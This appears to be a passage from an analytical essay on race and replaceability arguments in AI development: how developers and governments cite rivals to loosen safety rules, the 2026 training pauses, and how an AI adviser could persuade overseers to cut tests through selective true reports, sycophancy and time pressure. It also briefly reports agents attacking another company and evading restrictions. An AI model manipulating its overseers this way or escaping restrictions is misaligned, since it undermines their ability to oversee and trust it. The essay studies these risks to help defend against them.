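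Other differences make executives more vulnerable to the excuse than students in a laboratory are. Executives face the same decision with each release, and group members in the charity experiment became more selfish when they repeated their decision just once. Some executives also joined the industry already believing, as Amodei does, that others would build powerful AI if they did not, whereas a student who first meets the excuse in a laboratory has not built a career on it.

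People in power do use these arguments. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the American energy company Enron, who helped hide its losses and later went to prison. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but added that this did not excuse him. They also quote Boris Johnson, then a British minister, who told Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take its place. Neither statement shows that the argument changed a decision. Fastow was looking back on his crimes and Johnson was defending sales that Britain was already making, so both men may have adopted the argument after making their choices.

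## How have developers and governments used them to loosen rules?

Fastow and Johnson were both defending conduct that was already under way. When an AI developer rewrites its safety policy, it publishes its reasons with the new rule, so readers can see both the argument it relied on and the change it used that argument to justify. These may not be its real reasons, but they show what the company thinks will justify a looser rule.

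Anthropic is the fullest example. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and gave competition as a main reason.

### The old promise and its exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the change, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It tied these safeguards to thresholds of dangerous ability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed stronger protection against misuse and theft.

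If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the total risk and invest heavily in persuading the American government to regulate.

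This is a weaker form of the replaceability argument, since it claims that Anthropic's contribution would be small rather than zero. But a dangerous rival makes that contribution small only if the two models would cause much the same harm. In the earlier invented example where both companies release and the risks are independent, the company's less-tested model adds 5.4 points to the total, almost as much as the 6 points it would add without the rival.

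### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company said it faced a "collective action problem" because the total risk from AI depends on many developers. It described its old policy as a commitment to make its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. That description leaves out the footnote, which let Anthropic take other developers' conduct into account.

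In the central passage, Anthropic considered what would happen if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without strong ones. It gave two reasons why the world could end up less safe. First, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is the careless-rival argument. Second, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. This is a lost-lead argument, although the main loss is safety work rather than money or military power. It resembles Aschenbrenner's case for protecting a lead now and using it to work on safety later.

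Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it loosened the rule based on a forecast. Under the old footnote, it could lower its safeguards only when a rival had crossed a threshold without protection or was about to. Overseers can often check whether a rival has released an unsafe model, but they can only estimate whether a rival will release one.

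Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a simpler reason, telling TIME that the company felt that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. This is a replaceability argument. He also said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a premise that all three arguments share. The policy's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is stronger than Kaplan's claim that it would not help. It needs more evidence because it requires that rivals would both carry on and be more dangerous than Anthropic would be after loosening its own rules.

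Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the change. Its evaluators often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The federal government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. A company on its own might also be unable to build the safeguards that more powerful models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

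Even if the last of these makes the safeguards impossible, Anthropic could still keep its old promise to hold a model back until they existed, because a company can always choose not to build something. Anthropic needs the race argument to explain why it would go ahead without the safeguards.

Anthropic's own record is evidence against some of this pessimism. The company reported that it had introduced its first set of stronger safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own first policy. Those rivals responded with more caution, but companies that copy a written policy or a filter for dangerous questions may not copy a long and expensive delay.

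### What the new policy still requires

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help amateurs make known kinds of biological weapon, the company expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is widest for the most dangerous models, those that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan promises less than this, listing efforts that include ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports.

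An appendix on competitors restores part of the old promise. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company will delay such a model in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
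2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Many hard cases meet the conditions of neither commitment. In the four-week example, the company has no clear lead and does not know how careful its rival is. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and the appendix requires a delay only when the evidence is clear or strong. Doubt about rivals therefore weakens the commitment to delay. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution also depends on the size of its lead.

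Anthropic did make the argument harder to use quietly. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, its risk report must cover what it knows about competitors' models and precautions, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the report needs approval from both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

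An executive's passing remark about a rival would not meet these requirements. But the policy defines such a comparison as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Part of the dispute is whether those risks are unavoidable, because a rival's caution may depend on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the competitor appendix.

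### What critics made of it

According to Semafor, a board member defended the change by contrasting the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. A developer that expects to be tempted to loosen its rules when rivals advance has the same reason to bind itself beforehand. The comparison therefore supports the old policy more than the new one, unless the pressure to hurry reflects a real danger.

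Futurism said Anthropic's reasoning might be partly true but called it a spurious justification. It argued that Anthropic should keep leading by example even though it cannot control its competitors, especially as the political climate may change. Futurism also noted that on the day Anthropic announced the policy, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly gave Amodei an ultimatum to relax the company's restrictions on military use, with a $200 million contract at stake. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not about when to pause training. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

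Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI were more sympathetic. Their *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow in practice. It welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's account of itself. The researchers worried most that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In that case, Anthropic might be right that its own change added little risk, yet still raise the total risk by giving rivals a precedent.

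In July 2026 a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The companies may have been copying each other, or they may all have faced the same costs and the same lack of regulation. Telling which would require knowing which company moved first and what reasons the others gave.

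### Competitor clauses at other developers

Other developers' rules also take competitors into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It can do so only under strict conditions, which the table compares with Anthropic's.

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
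|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk and press for American regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
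| Anthropic, February 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on a comparison with rivals | Go ahead with its models | Explain the comparison in a risk report and, if it is a major reason, get approval from the board and the trust |

OpenAI's conditions come closest to those for a sound replaceability argument, although OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The company must look at what a rival has done, not what it might do, and must judge the effect on total risk. If OpenAI applies that test honestly, it cannot use the clause where the two models' harms would add up. The duty to remain more protective than the rival also prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. That duty does less to stop a slow decline, because a third developer with no such clause can keep lowering the standard that the others have to beat.

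In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This goes further in one respect than OpenAI's clause, which lets the rules change only after a rival releases something dangerous, because rivals' failure to adopt similar safeguards may be enough for Google DeepMind not to adopt its own.

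Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison with other models into the definition of its highest risk level, which it reserved for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a terrorist could cause the same catastrophe with another developer's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Meta therefore needed no separate exception for competitors, because a rival's release could take a model out of the highest category without anyone deciding to relax a rule. This resembles the problem with a rising baseline, where each developer measures itself against the risks that others have already added.

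### Governments make the same argument

Governments usually rely on the lost-lead argument, with another state as the rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls their version the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling AI oversight makes a country safer by helping it win the race. He counters that AI leads do not last, that clear rules often help companies innovate and attract investment, and that unsafe AI harms the country that builds it by spreading tools for propaganda and biological weapons.

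On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Defenders of deregulation can use the same figures to argue that a month's delay is more likely to change who is ahead when the rival is close behind. They are right, but if countries can overtake each other this easily, falling behind is less likely to do the lasting damage that the lost-lead argument assumes. The argument works only if there is reason to think that some future lead will be permanent, for example because AI rapidly improves itself.

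In the United States, the argument has mostly worked against binding law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei recalling a 2025 attempt to block state regulation of AI with no federal law to replace it. By the autumn of 2026 the federal position had become more mixed. Scripps News reported that Anthropic and several other leading companies had signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models. The White House had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline suggests that the White House did not believe China would exploit any contact. But because the agreement with the companies relied on self-policing, each of them can still cite its competitors as a reason to relax its checks.

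The arguments of companies and governments also support each other. Anthropic gave the "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for no longer binding itself unilaterally, and opponents of regulation point to China. The company waits for the government, the government watches China, and China may be watching American companies. Each can describe its own caution as conditional on another's. Such promises can keep everyone careful if each party sees the others being careful, as in the coordination game, but they can also give every party an excuse to be less careful at the same time.

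### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's rewrite, events began to test the claim that no company can slow down alone. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another agent got round its restrictions. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An OpenAI executive had told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough".

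These decisions show that developers can stop while rivals carry on. They are weaker evidence that developers will hold back for the public's sake, because a company whose agents break into other firms' systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop. When the danger falls on the developer itself, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, caution can also be in its own interest. A replaceability argument is also hard to make when OpenAI's agents attack somebody, because a rival's release would not have caused the same attack.

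On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had written that if one company does not build AI, others will do so nearly as fast. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took that earlier essay as a commitment to racing. Now Amodei argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

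1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify compliance.

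Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It did not make the other two conditional on each other, and Amodei wrote that countries and companies don't have to take the steps strictly in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should also voluntarily set standards together, because laws can take time.

Rivals replied within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the need to slow down and promised the same access for evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race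 They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

Altman's promise looks like an example of Amodei's race to the top, but there are other possible explanations. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so he may already have been moving that way, and the Hugging Face attack gave every developer the same reason to worry. The attack may have turned what they saw as a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Chief executives' public agreement to slow down is consistent with this, although such statements are easy to make.

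The evaluators matter more than the statements, because a company can respond to a rival's caution only if it can see that caution. thezvi praised both companies for letting evaluators in but reported that the companies had not given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders cannot verify much of a company's caution.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, used the race argument against a slowdown. He and others warned that it would let adversaries with no such scruples catch up. Yet Berkowitz reported that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, their call for pacing was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slowing down hands the lead to China, a voluntary slowdown would do so as well. But the dare was a reasonable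 test of sincerity, since a company that asks for a law can show that it means it by accepting some of the disadvantages first.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei himself accepts a version of the lost-lead argument. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create serious risks to national security. His version leaves room for caution within that limit, unlike the version held by people who reject all delay and treat any lost time as a defeat.

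How long the United States can afford to delay depends on the estimate of its lead over China. Amodei has put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic's six-week delay, which he announced in November, is about a quarter of a six-month lead and about an eighth of a twelve-month one. Four such delays would use up nearly all of the shorter lead if China kept going at full speed and the United States never regained the time. A government can also extend the lead without relaxing any checks, which is why Amodei favours tighter controls on advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models.

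thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are other ways to restrain China. He also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful because it isolates the race argument. Someone who objects only to losing the race should welcome a pause that includes the rival. Someone who would still object has another reason, such as the benefits of AI, and should defend that reason directly. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first is a race argument. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, although thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

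### What a lone delay can show

Anthropic's November decision is a better test than the summer's pauses, because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

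In February Anthropic refused to promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and in November it delayed training without waiting for them to do the same. These decisions are consistent, since the company gave up a duty to stop but kept the freedom to do so. But rivals can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a binding promise, because a competitor that wants to match Anthropic's caution cannot know whether that caution will last until its own next release. Anthropic may be trying to address this problem. In October it published a plan to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

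People who say that nobody can slow down alone sometimes mean that no company could afford it. The delays of 2026 are evidence that a company can, at least for weeks at a time. Amodei described earlier launch delays as "costly", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost little or to win over cautious customers, so the rise doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped for a year.

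Others mean that slowing down unilaterally would do no good. The delays provide much less evidence about this claim. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Their proposal did not itself stop any training. Amodei does not count on rivals to follow him, and argues that only a law can secure widespread compliance.

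He has also said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security work is not far enough along by January. If a competitor releases a stronger model before then, Anthropic's overseers will face much the same choice as the company with four weeks of testing left.

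## Why are they easy for an AI system to use on its overseers?

Overseers in that position would probably ask an AI system how close the competitor was and what they would lose by delaying longer. The system could have a goal that further testing would obstruct, or tend to give its users answers they like. In either case, a race or replaceability argument would suit it better than most other arguments for dropping a check.

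### How well AI systems persuade people

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with a control group, which chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems raised it.

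| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | Extra rise with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had picked the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

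A shift of about 13 points is too small to reverse a firm opinion, but it can decide a close question. Of the participants who first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

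The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also found that information was persuasive. It had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, using eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than that plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener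 added less than half a point on average, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that another team found a clear benefit from tailoring. That paper also describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters with facts and evidence, so the result is not limited to Britain.

These abilities would help an AI system argue for almost anything, but race and replaceability arguments also have features that make them hard for overseers to resist.

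### An argument that accepts the danger

Suppose an AI adviser is trying to get the company to cancel its final four weeks of tests. It could claim that a fault in the testing software caused the worrying behaviour, but if an engineer reran the test and the behaviour came back, the overseers would have caught the adviser in a false statement. If the adviser instead reports the behaviour accurately and argues that the rival's model will be worse, the rerun confirms its report. Each new safety finding then makes the adviser look more reliable without weakening its argument.

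The adviser can mislead its overseers while being right about nearly everything. In the earlier break-even example, raising the rival's estimated chance of being first from 50% to 70% reversed the decision, although the estimates of each model's danger stayed the same. Overseers who checked only the adviser's safety figures would find nothing wrong.

People who take the danger seriously accept such arguments, as Anthropic did when it loosened its policy in February 2026. Nothing suggests that an AI system proposed that change, but an AI adviser making the same argument could cite it as a precedent set by a careful company. Overseers would then be less likely to think the argument came from a faulty system.

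### Claims about a rival's secret work

These arguments depend mostly on a premise about the rival. Overseers can read their own test logs, but they cannot inspect another company's training runs, safety results or release plans. The rival has reasons to hide its problems and may exaggerate its progress to attract investors. An adviser has to estimate the rival's release date from public posts, benchmark scores and rumours, and the same evidence can support a date next week or next spring.

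Knowing about a subject gives people some protection against AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Overseers know a great deal about their own model but much less about the rival's, so much of their expertise doesn't help them judge a claim about the rival.

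Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Those conversations were about public policy, so a suspicious participant could have looked up the facts afterwards, but nobody outside the rival can check claims about its unreleased model.

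Overseers may be unable to tell that a forecast was bad even after the predicted date has passed. Suppose the adviser warns that the rival will release in nineteen days, and the company cuts its tests and releases first. If the rival follows three weeks later, the adviser appears to have been right. If the rival takes three months, the adviser can say that the company's release led it to delay and improve its model. The overseers will never see what the rival would have done if they had waited. A human analyst who kept raising false alarms would eventually lose colleagues' respect, but *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems lack the reputational concerns that restrain people.

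Overseers often don't know how close a rival is. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This matters because doubt about the rival usually favours caution. Overseers who admit they don't know the rival's release date have a reason to keep testing and look for better information. If they accept an AI adviser's estimate that the release is nineteen days away, they have a deadline to meet instead.

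### Too little time to check

A listener can usually spend a week checking an argument without affecting whether it is true. A race argument is different because it implies that the week's delay is itself harmful. If the rival really is nineteen days away, seven days of checking use up more than a third of the time left. Overseers who want to verify the claim have to delay, which is what the adviser has warned them against. The adviser does not need to hurry them, because the argument already gives them a reason to hurry.

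People think less carefully when they are rushed. An experiment cited in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) used the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and found that time pressure hindered deliberation and a delay improved it. Overseers have staff and records, so the puzzle results are only a rough guide to how they would handle a deadline.

The volume of AI-written argument makes the shortage of time worse. The unrestricted AI systems in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. If an overseer's staff needed ten minutes to check each claim, checking one conversation would take them more than six hours. By then the overseer could have had several more conversations. Staff would have to choose which claims to check, and they might ask the adviser which ones mattered most.

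People who cannot check an answer may adopt it as their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI system's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a narrow task, such as arithmetic, but keep control of the reasoning. An overseer who asks an AI system to count the failures in a test log is offloading, while one who asks it whether to cancel the remaining tests, then presents the answer to the board as a personal judgement, has surrendered the decision. The students in the study spent less time on mathematics problems when they used AI, and learned less from them. Their behaviour varied with supervision, so overseers who have to defend their reasoning to a board may surrender less.

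Urgency also leads overseers to decide while persuasion is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month. This fading limits the damage when people have months to reconsider, but overseers may decide on a release within days and be unable to reverse it. If they finished the four weeks of tests first, the adviser's influence might fade considerably before they decided.

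### A belief the company already holds

An AI adviser would meet less resistance telling overseers that they are in a race than telling them that their tests are worthless, which would contradict people who had spent years designing those tests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged competition between developers or states to be among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations continued as they were.

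The experts described the race as a danger, so their answers support an agreement to slow down at least as much as they support hurrying. But those answers also make the adviser's first premise easy to accept. A cautious overseer who worries about racing already believes that rivals are cutting corners, and the adviser can use that worry to argue for cutting the company's own tests.

Some developers have built the belief into their account of why they exist. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less about safety. The claim that powerful AI is coming regardless is the premise of a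 replaceability argument, applied to the whole technology, and the rest is the careless-rival argument.

Anthropic adds that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is central to its mission, because money pays for research on advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This may all be true, but it also means that releasing a model sooner can seem right to the same people who would profit from it. Overseers have little incentive to look for the flaw in an argument when accepting it seems right and also makes the company money. An adviser that argued for a year's delay would have to overcome both the moral and the financial case for release.

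Anthropic's bet that it should be at the frontier does not imply that it should cut any particular test. Concluding that it should drop four weeks of testing requires further premises about how close the rival is and what the tests would find. An overseer who already accepts the bet may not notice that the adviser has supplied those premises.

### True facts can be enough

An adviser can make this case without lying. In one part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information. It made more false claims than when it was told to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The amount of relevant information seems to have mattered more than whether it was false.

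In practice, though, the most persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the models averaged about 6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. Overseers who check an adviser's claims may therefore catch some errors. But the fabrication test suggests that an adviser could avoid false claims without losing much influence, as long as it had enough true claims that supported its position.

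Suppose the rival is months from release, and an AI adviser finds two pieces of news about it each day. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of misleadingly suggesting that release is near. The adviser reports one piece a day, always choosing an alarming one if it has any. Each day there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two is alarming, so over 25 days the overseers get about 16 alarming reports and 9 reassuring ones, all of them true.

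An overseer who starts out undecided, and assumes that the adviser picks its news at random, should now be about 94% confident that the rival is close. If the adviser had picked at random, the overseer would typically have seen 10 alarming reports and 15 reassuring ones, and would be only 12% confident. Fact-checking the reports would not reveal that the adviser had not picked them at random. The overseer would have to find out what the adviser left out, or how it chose.

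An overseer who knew exactly how the adviser chooses what to report could solve the problem. The adviser sends a reassuring report only when both pieces of news are reassuring, which would happen on about 4 days in 25 if the rival were close. An overseer who counted 9 reassuring reports in 25 days could therefore infer that the rival was probably far away. But an overseer is unlikely to know the rule so precisely, and the adviser may choose differently from one conversation to the next.

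Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a related problem with the same 60% figure. Their simulated user updates beliefs perfectly from the evidence. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot chooses a fact that supports it. This makes the user more confident and more likely to repeat the opinion, which brings more support. Some of these users became at least 99% confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it. Neither did warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, though it helped, because they still had to work out how sycophantic it was. The simulation involved no real people, but it implies that intelligence and awareness of the problem would not fully protect an overseer.

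### Why no bad intent is needed

The chatbot in that simulation only agrees with whatever the user has just suggested, without trying to convince them of anything in particular. An AI adviser could similarly push its overseers towards cutting tests, even if it had no plan to escape oversight.

Real models often flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

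Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that was either sycophantic, at about the rate of commercial models, or not. Participants with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so this preference can make the next model more sycophantic.

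A chief executive who asks "Can we risk losing four weeks to our rival?" has hinted at an answer. A sycophantic adviser will list the ways that losing four weeks would hurt the company, and the chief executive may consider this excellent advice. Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, which differ from company strategy, where colleagues can contradict the adviser. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and developers may have reduced sycophancy since.

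One of their exploratory findings was that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view. In a race, an adviser that neglects the rival's view in the same way is unlikely to mention how the rival might respond.

A model may also repeat reasoning that it has learned. People have written a great deal about AI races, and models have probably learned from some of it. Anthropic also gives Claude its own version of the race argument, the calculated bet, near the beginning of the constitution, which the company says plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic believes that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of itself. If so, a model that learns why Anthropic builds dangerous technology might also come to treat competition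 as a good reason to hurry in smaller decisions.

Other parts of the constitution discourage this. Anthropic tells Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, and warns against making Claude obsequious. Anthropic also admits that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends. We can only guess whether the passage about competition affects Claude's advice until someone tests it. Anthropic could do so by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passage and one without, and asking both about delays.

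Ordinary training can make a model more persuasive and less accurate without the developer intending either change. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. Overseers who replace their AI adviser with an updated version may therefore get one that influences them more even though its claims are less accurate.

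### One adviser, several developers

The effects described so far concern one company, but several companies may consult the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds and controls persuasive AI could bias disputes by deciding which positions it will argue for. Equal access would not prevent this, because everyone would be using the same biased system, and a bias that nobody chose would spread in the same way.

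In the coordination game, two careful companies both cut their checks because each was pessimistic about the other. A single model advising both companies could create that pessimism just by giving each the same gloomy estimate of the other. Its copies would not have to communicate or share secrets. Once both companies had cut their checks, the estimates would appear correct, and the overseers would have more reason to trust the model next time.

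When several developers share an adviser, they are more likely to all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of receiving advice so pessimistic that it cuts its tests. On average, one developer cuts its tests whether or not they share an adviser. But the chance that all five cut their tests together rises from about 1 in 3,000 with separate advisers whose mistakes are independent to 1 in 5 with a shared adviser.

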